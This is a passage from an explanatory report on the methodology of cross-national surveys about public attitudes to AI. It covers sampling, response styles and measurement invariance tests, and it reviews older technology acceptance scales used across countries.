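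Random sampling doesn't guarantee a representative sample either, because most people decline to take part. Pew recruits its American panel from randomly chosen addresses, but the cumulative response rate, which accounts for people who refused to join or dropped out, was 3 per cent. Weighting corrects for known differences such as age and education, but not for unmeasured ones such as a greater interest in technology.

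Chance can also produce differences between countries. In a survey for Google, Ipsos (2026) put the margin of error for a national sample of 1,000 at plus or minus 5.3 percentage points after weighting. A difference of less than about 7 points between two countries with samples of that size could easily be due to chance.

### Who has no opinion

The World Values Survey, a long-running academic study, asks whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Its eighth wave has a response code for people who have not heard of AI. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analysed provisional data from 40,960 people in 24 countries, including Egypt and Morocco.

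| Response | People | Share of all respondents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Good for humanity | 19,389 | 47.3 |
| Bad for humanity | 14,414 | 35.2 |
| Had not heard of AI | 4,730 | 11.5 |
| Don't know | 1,963 | 4.8 |
| No answer, not asked or unavailable | 464 | 1.1 |

The favourable share was 57 per cent among people who chose good or bad, and 47 per cent among all respondents. Both figures are correct, but using the first for one country and the second for another would show a 10-point difference even if people in both countries had answered identically.

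The problem is worse in some countries than the totals suggest. The data for Morocco and Singapore contain no "had not heard of AI" answers. Flanders and Nungsari think this may come from the questionnaire or its translation. It would be surprising if every Moroccan respondent had heard of AI. Those who hadn't may have said "don't know" or just picked an answer.

The treatment of "don't know" answers also affects estimates of how many people can evaluate AI. Flanders and Nungsari compare people who chose good or bad with those who had not heard of AI, leaving out "don't know". Nobody in Morocco or Singapore is in the second group, so by this definition everyone counted there can evaluate AI. When they also counted "don't know" as being unable to evaluate AI, the estimate for one country changed by 32.4 percentage points. That change is in the share of people with an opinion, not in how favourable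 their opinions are. But leaving out people without an opinion can make a population look more favourable than it is. If a third of adults have no opinion and 60 per cent of the rest are favourable, only 40 per cent of all adults are favourable.

Pew, by contrast, described AI in one sentence and then asked all respondents how they felt about it, including those who had heard nothing about it before.

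| Country | Interview | Had heard nothing about AI (%) | No answer on excitement or concern (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Face to face | 49 | 10 |
| Indonesia | Face to face | 43 | 5 |
| India | Face to face | 35 | 26 |
| South Africa | Face to face | 34 | 10 |
| Nigeria | Face to face | 32 | 20 |
| Brazil | Face to face | 30 | 5 |
| Turkey | Face to face | 25 | 20 |
| South Korea | Telephone | 21 | 1 |
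| United Kingdom | Telephone | 10 | 2 |
| Germany | Telephone | 4 | 1 |

In Indonesia, 43 per cent of people had heard nothing about AI, but only 5 per cent did not say how they felt about it. So at least 38 per cent of Indonesians expressed feelings about something they had apparently not heard of before the survey. In Kenya the figure is at least 39 per cent. These answers are hardly lasting evaluations, which is what psychologists mean by attitudes. Some of these people may have chosen "equally concerned and excited" as a safe reply, since it was the most common answer in both countries.

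Gallup decided to ask about awareness first and to skip the attitude questions for people who haven't heard of AI. Lau and Nugroho's *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* describes tests of the questions on 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain. An abstract definition of AI confused people more than it helped, and most took "AI" to mean chatbots. The final wording instead mentions common uses, such as writing text, and names tools familiar in each country. People who had heard of AI but didn't use it often had thoughtful opinions, so pollsters have little reason to skip the attitude questions for them.

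Attitudes in a country where many people have never heard of AI can look quite different depending on the pollster. Online surveys rarely reach those people, Gallup leaves them out of the attitude questions, and Pew includes whatever they answer.

### Habits of answering

A response style is a tendency to answer survey items in a particular way regardless of their content. Some people tend to agree with most statements, while others tend to disagree, choose the ends of the scale or stay in the middle. *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (Harzing, 2017) summarises three studies of response styles, including a 2006 survey in 26 countries. Northern and Western Europeans agreed less and disagreed more than others, while Southern Europeans and most Latin Americans did the reverse. Japan had the least agreement, the most disagreement and the most middle answers of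 all 26 countries.

Some of the odder results on AI fit this pattern. Latin Americans rated both the benefits and the risks of AI higher than most other people did, and the Japanese were unusually reluctant to agree with either hopeful or nervous statements. China fits less well, because Harzing found only medium levels of agreement and few extreme answers there, yet the Chinese are among the most enthusiastic about AI.

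Less evidence exists about Arab respondents, and the groups Harzing describes include no Arab country. *Extreme and acquiescence bias in a bi-ethnic population* (Baron-Epel et al., 2010) compared Arab and Jewish citizens of Israel and found that both agreeing and extreme answers were more common among the Arab respondents. This is a reason for caution with Arab data, but Arab citizens of Israel are a minority in a mostly Hebrew-speaking state and may answer surveys differently from Egyptians or Saudis.

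An agreeing style, meaning a habit of choosing higher numbers whatever the question, can't by itself explain the difference between Egypt and Britain in the Melbourne data. On five-point scales, Egyptians rated the benefits of AI 0.8 points higher than Britons did and the risks 0.2 points lower. If the habit raised Egyptians' ratings by 0.3 points relative to Britons', correcting for it would reduce the gap in benefits to 0.5 points but increase the gap in risks to 0.5. If it explained the whole gap in benefits, Egyptians' corrected risk ratings would be a full point lower than Britons'. An agreeing style could therefore make a difference in perceived risks look like a difference in perceived benefits.

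A tendency to choose the ends of a scale affects average scores more than the percentage who agree. If 70 per cent of people in each of two countries agree with a favourable statement and 30 per cent disagree, a report of the share who agree would show no difference between them. But on a five-point scale, the average would be 3.4 in a country where everyone chose 4 or 2, and 3.8 in one where everyone chose 5 or 1.

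Response styles can also change how acceptance and fear seem to be related. Suppose each has a variance of 1 across a population and their covariance is −0.4, so their true correlation is −0.40: people who accept AI more tend to fear it less. Now suppose people also differ in how readily they agree with statements. This tendency has a variance of 0.3, is unrelated to either attitude, and raises both scores by the same amount. Each observed score then has a variance of 1 + 0.3 = 1.3, and the covariance becomes −0.4 + 0.3 = −0.1. The observed correlation is

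−0.1 / 1.3 ≈ −0.08

Acceptance and fear now look almost unrelated, and people look more ambivalent than they are. More generally, if the true correlation is r and the tendency to agree has variance s, the observed correlation is (r + s) / (1 + s). If s is 0.3, even two exactly opposite attitudes (r = −1) would have an observed correlation of only −0.54.

The ATAI can't distinguish a tendency to agree with any statement from real ambivalence about AI. Both of its acceptance items are favourable to AI and all three fear items are unfavourable, so someone who agrees with everything scores high on both scales. Adding a reversed acceptance item, such as "I distrust AI", would help, because that person would agree with both it and "I trust artificial intelligence", while someone who really trusted AI would agree only with the second. Without a reversed item, a strong tendency to agree produces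 much the same answers as a weak relationship between acceptance and fear.

Ambivalence should not all be dismissed as a habit of answering, though. When Gallup's interviewers asked people whether AI made them more hopeful or more worried, many resisted choosing. One Indian woman said she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". A man in South Africa was proud of using ChatGPT in his company but worried about jobs and even human survival.

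Researchers also cannot simply subtract a country's known response style from its AI scores. Reynolds, Diamantopoulos and Simintiras (2006), in *The impact of response styles on the stability of cross-national comparisons*, found that national differences in response style changed with the format of the question. Harzing's later work suggests possible reasons. Seven-point scales produced fewer middle and extreme answers than five-point ones, but had little effect on the tendency to agree or disagree. People who knew more about a subject also gave more extreme answers to some questions, presumably because they were more confident. A correction calculated from a five-point questionnaire about work may therefore not suit an eleven-point questionnaire about AI.

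### Whom people compare themselves with

The statement "I fear artificial intelligence" doesn't specify a standard for measuring fear, so people may judge how fearful they are by comparing themselves with those around them. *What's Wrong With Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* (Heine et al., 2002) showed that this tendency, called the reference-group effect, can hide cultural differences. Experts agreed that East Asians were more collectivist than North Americans, but ordinary questionnaires didn't show this. When the researchers specified which group people should compare themselves with, the expected difference became larger.

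Suppose Nigerians' acceptance of AI really averages 8 out of 10 and Finns' averages 4, and everyone lowers their answer by half their own country's average. Nigerians would then average 4 and Finns 2. The difference between the countries would halve, but differences between individuals within each country would stay the same. This effect would therefore make surveys understate national differences, whereas the usual suspicion is that they exaggerate them. It may also partly explain why Bautista and colleagues found that countries account for so little of the variation.

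This problem probably affects some items more than others. Respondents may answer "I trust artificial intelligence" by comparing themselves with others, whereas "Artificial intelligence will cause many job losses" is a prediction about the world, although people may disagree about what counts as "many". If items do differ in this way, national differences on the ATAI could depend partly on which items a researcher looks at. Heine and colleagues didn't study attitudes to technology, so the size of the effect for AI is unknown.

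### What survives, and what would help

Sampling and response styles can't easily explain why people in rich English-speaking countries are so uneasy about AI. Almost everyone in these countries has heard of AI, and their unease stands out in both Pew's data and the online surveys. Pew's question also doesn't ask people to agree with a statement, so a habit of agreeing should have little effect on the answers. Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) also reports high levels of worry in Western countries more broadly, although optimism outweighed concern across the 37 countries as a whole.

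The broader idea that poorer countries are more hopeful about AI is less certain. Flanders and Nungsari sorted the World Values Survey countries into three groups by their values. Among people who gave an opinion, 66 per cent were favourable to AI in the group made up of Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, compared with 61 per cent in a mostly rich group that includes the United States, Sweden and Japan. In the third group, ten countries in Africa, Latin America and Asia that include Nigeria, Kenya, Colombia and Pakistan, 57 per cent were favourable. The high figure for the first group suggests that favourable views in Egypt and Morocco aren't just a product of online panels. But the third group was the least favourable, although online surveys might lead one to expect it to be the most hopeful. The comparison with other surveys is rough because the question forces a choice between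 good and bad, and the answers leave out people who hadn't heard of AI.

Absolute levels of optimism are even weaker evidence. In September 2026, Gallup and Pew surveys, each covering 37 countries, appeared within a week of each other. In Gallup's survey, positive feelings about AI outnumbered negative ones in 34 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Pew's survey found widespread pessimism about AI's effect on jobs and inequality (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). People can feel good about AI and still expect it to eliminate jobs, so neither survey shows that the world is simply optimistic or pessimistic.

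Researchers could reduce several of these problems fairly easily. Scale developers can include favourable and unfavourable items within both acceptance and fear, so that a habit of agreeing cancels out within each score. But some people misread reversed items, which can create a separate pattern in the data, as may have happened with the ATTARI-12. Asking people to rank options also avoids the problem, because nobody can agree with everything in a ranking. Harzing and colleagues found that this removed the agreeing, disagreeing, middle and extreme styles altogether. However, rankings show only which option a person prefers, so they can't show whether one country fears AI more than another.

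Anchoring vignettes are meant to correct for differences in the standards people use when they rate themselves. Respondents rate themselves and also a few imaginary people, for example someone who lets a chatbot choose their medicine and someone who asks it only for recipes. If people in one country say that the recipe user trusts AI "a lot" and people in another say "a little", researchers can adjust the self-ratings for that difference. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King et al., 2004) applied this method to questions about political influence. Chinese respondents rated their own say in government higher than Mexican respondents did, but the order reversed after the vignette adjustment. The method works only if people everywhere understand the vignettes in the same way and apply the same standard to themselves as to the imaginary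 people.

Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation, uses a probability panel for its American polls, in which every adult has a known chance of selection, because this reduces the bias from people choosing to take part. Its questionnaire also lists a fictitious AI service, and Ipsos removes anyone who selects it, which catches some careless respondents. Neither step corrects for differences in how Egyptians and Americans use the answer scale. Vignettes are meant to do that, but they can't make up for a sample that leaves out Egyptians who are offline. A survey that compares countries therefore needs both probability sampling and vignettes, and it needs to publish how many people had never heard of AI or said they didn't know.

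## How can one test whether a scale works the same way in two countries?

However good the samples from Egypt and Britain are, researchers can compare average scores only if the questionnaire relates to the attitude in the same way in both countries. The most popular check, according to *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023), is multi-group confirmatory factor analysis. Researchers fit the same factor model to both countries' data at once, then require more and more of the model's parameters to be equal across countries. If the model still fits about as well, they treat those parameters as equal, which is called measurement invariance. The paper cites a review that found very few comparative studies check for invariance at all.

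Each item follows the same equation as before, answer = intercept + loading × attitude + error, but each country can now have its own intercept and loading. Measurement invariance means that the intercepts and loadings are the same in every country. Average attitudes can still differ widely between countries, and invariance makes it meaningful to compare them.

### Four levels of invariance

Researchers first test for configural invariance, which requires only that the same items belong to the same factors. For the ATAI, the items on trust and benefit would have to form one factor in both countries, and the items on fear, destruction and job losses would have to form another. The loadings can differ, although Leitgöb and colleagues suggest that standardised loadings should be above roughly 0.3 or 0.4 in every country. Configural invariance suggests that a similar attitude exists in both countries,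 but it isn't enough to compare any numbers between them.

Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, meaning that a one-unit rise in someone's acceptance raises their expected answer to the trust item by the same amount in either country. Researchers can then compare relationships, such as whether acceptance rises as steeply with education in Egypt as in Britain. They still can't compare averages, because people with the same level of acceptance may give different answers in the two countries.

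Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts, so people with the same attitude have the same expected answer wherever they live. Nickel and Weber (2024), in *Measurement Invariance and Quality of Attitudes Towards Immigration*, explain that researchers can then compare both the simple average of people's answers and the latent mean, which is the average of the factor as estimated by software.

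Strict invariance also requires measurement errors to vary equally in both countries. If it holds, a wider spread of scores in one country means that attitudes differ more there, not that people answer less consistently. Talik and colleagues note that researchers rarely test for strict invariance, which isn't needed to compare averages.

| Level | What must be equal | What researchers can compare |
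|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | Nothing numerical |
| Metric | Loadings as well | Relationships with other measures |
| Scalar | Intercepts as well | Averages |
| Strict | Error variances as well | The spread of raw scores |

### A gap with no difference in attitude

Suppose people in countries A and B have the same average acceptance of AI, which we set at zero. The expected answer to each item is then its intercept.

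| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Average attitude | 0 | 0 |
| Intercept of "I trust AI" | 5 | 6 |
| Intercept of "AI will benefit humankind" | 6 | 6 |
| Two-item average | 5.5 | 6.0 |

Country B scores half a point higher, although its people are no more accepting of AI. Larger samples would only make researchers more certain that the scores differ by half a point.

The test can detect this problem because the two items give different results. If people in B were really more accepting, they should score higher on both items, but they score a full point higher on trust and no higher on benefit. The test can't show which item works differently in B. The averages would be the same if people in B were one point more accepting (with loadings of 1) and the benefit item had an intercept one point lower there. So the true difference could be zero or a full point. To choose between these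 explanations, researchers need evidence from outside the data, such as a translator's opinion or interviews about what people took the items to mean.

If a national habit of choosing high numbers raised both intercepts by a point in country B, the test would not detect it, because the answers would look just like those of a more accepting population.

Unequal loadings bias answers by an amount that depends on a person's attitude. Suppose the trust item has an intercept of 5 in both countries, but a loading of 1 in country C and 0.5 in country D. People whose attitude is 2 units above zero would answer 7 in C and 6 in D, while people 2 units below zero would answer 3 in C and 4 in D. Enthusiasts in D would look less trusting than equally enthusiastic people in C, and sceptics in D would look more trusting than equally sceptical people in C, so no single correction to D's scores would fix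 both. Unequal loadings also distort the relationship between attitudes and other variables. If AI users are one unit more accepting than non-users in both countries, the gap on the trust item will be one point in C but only half a point in D, and a reader might wrongly conclude that acceptance is less strongly related to AI use in D.

### How much worse can the fit become?

Requiring a model's numbers to be equal in both countries nearly always makes it fit slightly worse, so researchers need a rule for how much worse is acceptable. In large samples, even trivial differences are statistically significant on the traditional chi-square test, so most researchers now use the cut-offs from Chen (2007), *Sensitivity of goodness of fit indexes to lack of measurement invariance*. At each step, the CFI should fall by no more than 0.01 and the RMSEA should rise by no more than 0.015.

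*A multigroup structural equation modeling analysis of students' perception, motivation, and performance* gives an example of this kind of test, comparing male and female students on a questionnaire about computational thinking.

| Model | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | 0.977 | 0.049 |
| Metric | 0.976 | 0.048 |
| Scalar | 0.966 | 0.056 |

The loadings were clearly similar enough. When the researchers also required equal intercepts, the CFI fell by exactly 0.010 and the RMSEA rose by 0.008. They therefore accepted scalar invariance, even though the chi-square test rejected it.

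Other researchers use different cut-offs. In *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, Meade, Johnson and Braddy (2008) simulated data that they knew were not invariant and found that a cut-off of 0.002 for the fall in CFI worked well in general. The students' questionnaire would have failed by that standard. But *Validation of the French fear of missing out (FoMO) scale* allowed a fall of 0.02, ten times as much. Calling a scale "invariant" therefore means little without the cut-off and the actual changes in fit.

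The rules are less reliable for very short scales because there is little to test. The ATAI has two acceptance items, one on trust and one on benefit, so a scalar test involves two acceptance intercepts. But the software must also estimate how much average acceptance differs between the countries, so the test can check only whether the two items imply the same difference. The three fear items allow two checks. Testing all of the ATAI's intercepts across two countries therefore adds only three degrees of freedom, as does testing its loadings.

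With so few degrees of freedom, a scale can fail the RMSEA rule by chance alone. Suppose 300 people in each of two countries answer the ATAI, and its loadings are equal in both countries. Suppose also that the configural model has a chi-square of 8 with 8 degrees of freedom, which is average for a correct model and gives an RMSEA of zero. The metric step adds three degrees of freedom, and a rise of about 4 in chi-square then pushes the RMSEA above 0.015. A rise that large happens by chance in roughly 20 to 30 per cent of samples, depending on which version of the RMSEA formula the software uses.

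Small samples can also hide real differences. With 100 people per country and a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the margin of error for the difference between two countries on a single item is about 0.7 points, so a half-point difference in intercepts could easily go unnoticed. Chen found that the same lack of invariance changes the fit indices less when one group is much larger than the other. A scale would therefore pass more easily in a study of 1,000 Egyptians and 100 Britons than in one with 550 of each.

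### Invariance within one country

Many validation studies test invariance only between men and women, or between younger and older people, in a single country. These tests help in comparing those groups but provide no evidence about whether the scale works the same way in another country. Men and women in Jordan answer the same Arabic translation, so if its word for "trust" is weaker than the English one, both will score higher on that item than British respondents with the same attitude. If the item's intercept is 6 for both sexes in Jordan and 5 for both sexes in Britain, the scale is invariant between the sexes in each country but not between the two countries.

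Nickel and Weber review two studies of attitudes to immigration that used the European Social Survey, a large academic survey that has repeated the same questions since 2002. Meuleman, Davidov and Billiet found full scalar invariance over time within each of 17 countries, but only partial invariance between them. Borgonovi and Pokropek examined 18 countries in later rounds and also found scalar invariance over time within each country, but only metric invariance between countries. A questionnaire can therefore work consistently in one country for years and still give averages that can't be compared with those of other countries.

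### When the intercepts differ

When a scalar test fails, researchers often settle for partial invariance. They let the intercept of the item that caused the failure differ between countries, keep the others equal, and compare the latent means. Putnick and Bornstein (2016), in *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting*, found partial invariance reported for about a third of the tests they reviewed. According to Nickel and Weber, the traditional advice is that at least two items per factor should have equal loadings and intercepts. More recent simulations suggest that one can be enough if researchers correctly identify the items that differ.

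This condition is hard to meet on a two-item scale. In the example of countries A and B, researchers who free the trust item will conclude that acceptance is the same in both, while researchers who free the benefit item will conclude that people in B are one point more accepting. Both models fit equally well. Even with partial invariance, the raw averages aren't comparable, because they still include the item that works differently.

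Alignment is a more automatic method for comparing many countries. It starts from the configural model and estimates national averages that leave most loadings and intercepts nearly equal across countries and only a few very different. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, reports that the method's developers, Asparouhov and Muthén, first suggested that comparisons would usually be valid if no more than about 20 per cent of the loadings and intercepts differed between countries, and later accepted higher percentages. The method works best when most items are unbiased. If most are biased in the same direction, alignment may wrongly identify the few unbiased items as the ones that differ.

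Researchers can also compare relationships between variables instead of averages, which requires only metric invariance. In the European immigration data, Nickel and Weber found equal loadings in every country except Finland in all nine rounds they examined, but equal intercepts only within certain groups of countries. They could therefore compare how strongly attitudes were related to education, for example, across most of Europe, even where they couldn't rank countries by their raw averages.

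The comparison should use slopes from the factor model, because ordinary correlations depend on how much error the scores contain. Suppose acceptance has a true correlation of 0.50 with AI use in two countries, and use is measured perfectly. If the acceptance score has a reliability of 0.90 in one country and 0.60 in the other, the observed correlations will be about 0.47 and 0.39. Acceptance would seem to matter less in the second country only because the scores there contain more error.

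Finding out why the intercepts differ can be more informative. Lomazzi, Reinl and Seddig (2026), in *Context Matters*, studied a European scale that asks people how concerned they are about the living conditions of various groups. They traced much of the problem to the items about "Europeans" and "immigrants", which could bring different groups to mind in different countries. They found that national conditions, such as the number of immigrants arriving and how close people felt to Europe, helped explain why the items worked differently. The term "artificial intelligence" is at least as vague, so someone who mostly encounters it as a chatbot and someone who mostly hears about it as surveillance are not really answering the same question.

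### Is invariance necessary?

Some researchers think these tests have become a needless obstacle. In *Non-invariance?* (2023, online 2021), Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues argue that much non-invariance arises because answer scales have ends, not because people understand items differently. On a scale from 0 to 10, a country with an average of 5 can have a standard deviation of up to 5, but one with an average of 9 can't have a standard deviation above 3. Where nearly everyone agrees, answers vary little and the items have less room to correlate. Loadings can then differ between countries simply because one public is more enthusiastic than the other.

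They would rather judge a scale by whether its national averages are related to other variables as theory predicts. Welzel had already argued this in a reply that Rudnev (2016) published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, complaining that scholars discard measures that are strongly related to outside variables because the items aren't consistent enough with one another. Welzel and Inglehart (2015) go further in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, arguing that items can correlate weakly among individuals and still form a meaningful measure of countries.

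This depends partly on what a score is for. Factor analysis assumes that an underlying attitude causes the answers, so the items ought to correlate. But some scores add up separate things. Bratt gives the example of alcohol, where a total of the units people drink is useful even if beer drinkers don't drink wine. One could similarly see the ATAI's fear score as a tally of separate worries about jobs and human survival, though its developers use it to measure a single attitude.

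In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022), Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues reply that Welzel's team gives too little theoretical reason for treating values as such a tally. They add that the argument about the ends of the scale does not account for factor models designed for answers in ordered categories. Their most important objection is that links with other measures are informative only if the scores are comparable.

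In *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, Fischer and colleagues also use simulations and real survey data to argue that a scale can correlate with other measures as predicted and still be biased. Suppose people in some countries tend to choose high numbers whatever the question. Their national averages will be higher for both trust in AI and trust in government, so the two will correlate across countries even if the attitudes are unrelated. A theorist who predicted the correlation would take it as proof that the AI scale works. An invariance test could also miss this habit if the habit raised all the answers equally, so the example counts against relying on either correlations or invariance tests alone. In *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel and his co-authors reject Fischer and colleagues' argument and again describe non-invariance as an arithmetic artefact of differing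 averages.

Kusano, Napier and Jost (2025), in *The Mismeasure of Culture*, say that invariance testing grew out of efforts to make intelligence and selection tests fair to individuals, and that researchers comparing societies often want to keep the differences such tests are meant to remove. They reanalysed an eight-item scale of how fair people in 30 countries consider their social system. Using alignment, they found that 52 per cent of the loadings and intercepts differed between countries, far more than the usual standard allows. Yet the unadjusted national averages correlated at 0.60 with ratings of how well each country was governed. The aligned scores correlated less closely with these ratings, and they placed Turkey, Serbia and Greece slightly above India, although people in those three countries were among the most critical of their system.

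Researchers should decide in advance which national differences belong to the thing they want to measure and which come from method, such as a poor translation or an unusual sample. Suppose people in a country with many call-centre workers agree more than people elsewhere that AI will cause many job losses, even though they are no more afraid of AI in general. An invariance test would flag that item, but the answers would reflect a real feature of life there. If the translation had dropped the word "many", the test might also flag the item, and researchers would need to correct the translation.

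Most of the national samples consisted largely of students. India also did not fit the pattern, since people there rated the system highly despite the country's poor governance scores. Moreover, a correlation with governance does not show that any particular country's average is accurate.

Bratt takes a position between the two sides and tests it on social and political trust, using 546,954 respondents from 39 countries in the European Social Survey. Simple national averages correlated at 0.98 or higher with aligned scores in every round, though the correlation was 0.79 for changes in political trust within Belgium over the years. Simple averages also made the estimates look more certain than they were. In the system-fairness data, unadjusted and aligned scores correlated at only 0.44, so simple averages may be adequate for one scale and misleading for another.

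A natural experiment in the same data shows that passing an invariance test isn't enough either. During the COVID-19 pandemic, nine of 31 countries replaced face-to-face interviews with questionnaires that people filled in themselves. Reported trust dropped only in those countries, probably because there was no interviewer to impress. The averages were clearly not comparable that year, but alignment detected no problem. For social trust, it flagged 6.9 per cent of loadings and intercepts, fewer than in the rounds before (7.6) and after (11.4). The same could happen in AI surveys that mix interview methods, as Pew's did.

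The alternative, checking national averages against outside evidence, works only with many countries. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that with just Japan and the United States, for example, it would be hard to tell which of their many differences explained a gap in scores. Researchers comparing one Arab and one British sample likewise can't check whether national averages follow a sensible pattern, so they have to rely on the invariance test, a careful translation and samples recruited in the same way.

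## What happened when older technology scales were used in new countries?

Researchers faced this problem long before AI attitude scales existed. From the 1990s, they took American questionnaires about office computers to Europe, Asia and the Arab world, and in the 2000s they took a Japanese questionnaire about robots to Western countries. Most of the computer studies tested whether people's beliefs about a technology predicted their use of it. Fewer tested whether the same average score meant the same thing in each country.

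### Usefulness and ease of use

The most popular questionnaires came from the Technology Acceptance Model, which Fred Davis developed in the United States in the 1980s. Perceived usefulness is the belief that a technology will improve one's performance at work, and perceived ease of use is the belief that using it will take no effort. In the model, these two beliefs determine whether people intend to use the technology. Ease also makes a technology seem more useful, so there are two equations:

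usefulness = a + b × ease + remainder

intention = c + d × usefulness + e × ease + remainder

A researcher who tests the model in a new country checks whether b, d and e are positive there, and how much of the variation in intention or use the two beliefs explain. These checks don't use national averages, so the model can pass even if the questionnaire gives the wrong average. For example, if a poor translation makes everyone rate usefulness one point lower, a and c change, but b, d, e and the share of variation explained stay the same.

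In the best-known early test, Straub, Keil and Brenner (1997) gave the same questionnaire about email to employees of three airlines, in the United States, Switzerland and Japan. *Impact of individualism and collectivism over the individual's technology acceptance behaviour* (Abbasi, Tarhini and colleagues, 2015) reports that the technology acceptance model explained 10 per cent of the variation in use in the American and Swiss samples (a correlation of about 0.32) but only 1 per cent in the Japanese one (about 0.10). Later papers, such as *The Value of TAM Antecedents in Global IS Development and Research*, usually say that the model held in the United States and Switzerland but not in Japan. Even the American figure was low, though, since Abbasi and colleagues say the model usually explains about 40 per cent of the variation.

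The Japanese result could mean that the theory was wrong for Japan or that the questionnaire worked badly there. Random error in the answers is unlikely to be the whole explanation. With a single belief as predictor,

observed share explained = true share × reliability of the belief score × reliability of the use measure

If both reliabilities were 0.80 in the United States, both would have to be about 0.25 in Japan for low reliability alone to reduce the share of variation explained to a tenth of the US figure. But the items may have had a different meaning in Japanese, or most respondents may have given similar answers near the middle of the scale, as Japanese respondents often do. Email use may also have depended on other things, since Japanese offices then relied heavily on fax. The share of variation explained isn't enough to tell which of these explanations apply.

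A comparison of three countries also cannot show that culture caused the difference, because the airlines and their countries differed in many other ways. Srite and Karahanna (2006), in *National Cultural Values in Technology Acceptance*, instead measured each person's cultural values. This lets researchers check whether, for example, people with more collectivist values respond differently to social pressure, even within one country.

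Davis left social pressure out of the final model, mostly for methodological reasons and partly because it added little to the prediction. Abbasi and colleagues included it, along with support from employers and government, when they surveyed 380 academics in Pakistan and Turkey about using the internet. Their model explained 39 per cent of the variation in intention to use it, and support mattered more in Pakistan, which they describe as the more collectivist society.

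A figure like 39 per cent can't be compared directly with the 10 per cent from the airlines, because intending to use something is different from using it. People also report their beliefs and intentions in the same questionnaire, so a habit of agreeing affects both. Suppose usefulness and intention have a true correlation of 0.40, so one explains 16 per cent of the variation in the other. If the habit adds a variance of 0.3 to each score, as in the earlier example, the correlation rises to 0.54 and the share explained rises to 29 per cent. A model can therefore seem to work better in a country only because people there differ more in how readily they agree.

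### Computers in Arab workplaces

A year after the airline study, Rose and Straub (1998) reported in *Predicting General IT Use* that they had tested the model successfully in five Arab countries. They asked about personal computing in general instead of a particular program, because they thought the obstacles in less developed countries might apply to computers as a whole. Arab respondents' beliefs about computers predicted their use of them, which supports the relationships in the model. It doesn't show that an Arab and an American who found computers equally useful would have chosen the same number on the questionnaire.

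In *Transfer of Information Technology to the Arab World*, Straub, Loch and Hill (2001) looked more directly at culture. Their research programme began with Arab-American businesspeople and Arab students at American universities, then moved to Jordan, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Lebanon and Sudan. They asked whether cultural beliefs made people resist new computer systems, and whether contact with technologically advanced societies had the opposite effect. They found that cultural beliefs very strongly predicted resistance and that contact with advanced societies also had an effect.

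The field data show that Arabs with certain beliefs were more resistant to technology than other Arabs. Because the data came only from Arab countries, they don't show whether Arabs were more resistant than other people, and the average level of resistance could have been lower than in Britain. Two of the five countries, Egypt and Saudi Arabia, are now among the most favourable to AI in the Melbourne study. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding, because cultural beliefs may explain why some people in a country are more reluctant than others even if the country as a whole is not reluctant.

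Later Arab studies give mixed evidence of the predictive power of the Technology Acceptance Model (TAM). *The Value of TAM Antecedents* found that factors that had predicted perceived usefulness and ease of use in North American organisations also predicted them among Saudi knowledge workers. In *User acceptance of computer technology at work in Arabian culture*, a study of 1,088 workers in one Arab country, TAM and its main rivals seemed to explain less than they had in Western studies. A theory of how innovations spread did better than TAM, and social pressure and people's sense of control over using computers were important.

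The comparison with Western studies is rough because it sets new Arab data beside other researchers' published results, and the workplaces, technologies and questions may all have differed. *Examining the moderating role of national culture* used a better design, collecting comparable data from college students in the United States, Chile and the United Arab Emirates. But it tested whether the model's relationships held across the three countries and whether culture explained differences in those relationships. Neither test requires the countries' average scores to be comparable.

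### Testing the questionnaire itself

Formal tests of measurement invariance came later, largely from research on trainee teachers. Teo and Luan (2008), in *A cross-cultural examination of the intention to use technology*, used 495 completed questionnaires to study trainees' plans to use computers in Singapore and Malaysia. Teo, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *Assessing the intention to use technology among pre-service teachers*, tested whether the questionnaire worked the same way in both countries and concluded that it did. The beliefs it measured predicted intention in both countries but explained much more of the variation in intention in Malaysia.

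This result is more informative than the Japanese airline result because the researchers had tested the questionnaire, which makes the items a less likely cause of the difference. The difference could still have arisen because the Malaysian trainees' opinions varied more, since a belief that nearly everyone shares can't explain much about why some people intend to use computers and others don't.

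*Exploring attitudes towards computer use among pre-service teachers* (Teo and Noyes, 2010) compared 395 trainee teachers from Singapore and the United Kingdom. The items formed the same factors with equal loadings in both countries, but only some of the intercepts were equal. Perceived usefulness influenced attitudes to computers less in the UK than in Singapore. The equal loadings are enough to support this comparison of influence, but the unequal intercepts make comparisons of the raw averages doubtful.

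The same questionnaire can therefore predict attitudes well in both countries and still give averages that can't be compared. Poor prediction in one country also doesn't prove that its averages are wrong. For example, if an airline requires all its staff to use email, their opinions of email will hardly predict who uses it, even if the questionnaire measures those opinions perfectly.

These tests also cover a narrow group. Trainee teachers in Singapore and Britain have similar levels of education and are preparing for the same job, and many Singaporeans are educated in English. Equal loadings across such similar groups are weak evidence that loadings would also be equal for an Arabic translation given to the general public.

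### A robot scale from Japan

The Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale (NARS) is a useful contrast to Western scales because it comes from Japan, where Tatsuya Nomura's team published it in 2004. People rate 14 statements from 1 to 5, and the scale gives separate scores for negative attitudes to interacting with robots, to robots' influence on society, and to emotions in interactions with robots. In the original Japanese data, this three-part structure fitted only moderately well (RMSEA = 0.080). The emotion score was also rather unstable, with a correlation of only 0.54 when the same people answered again.

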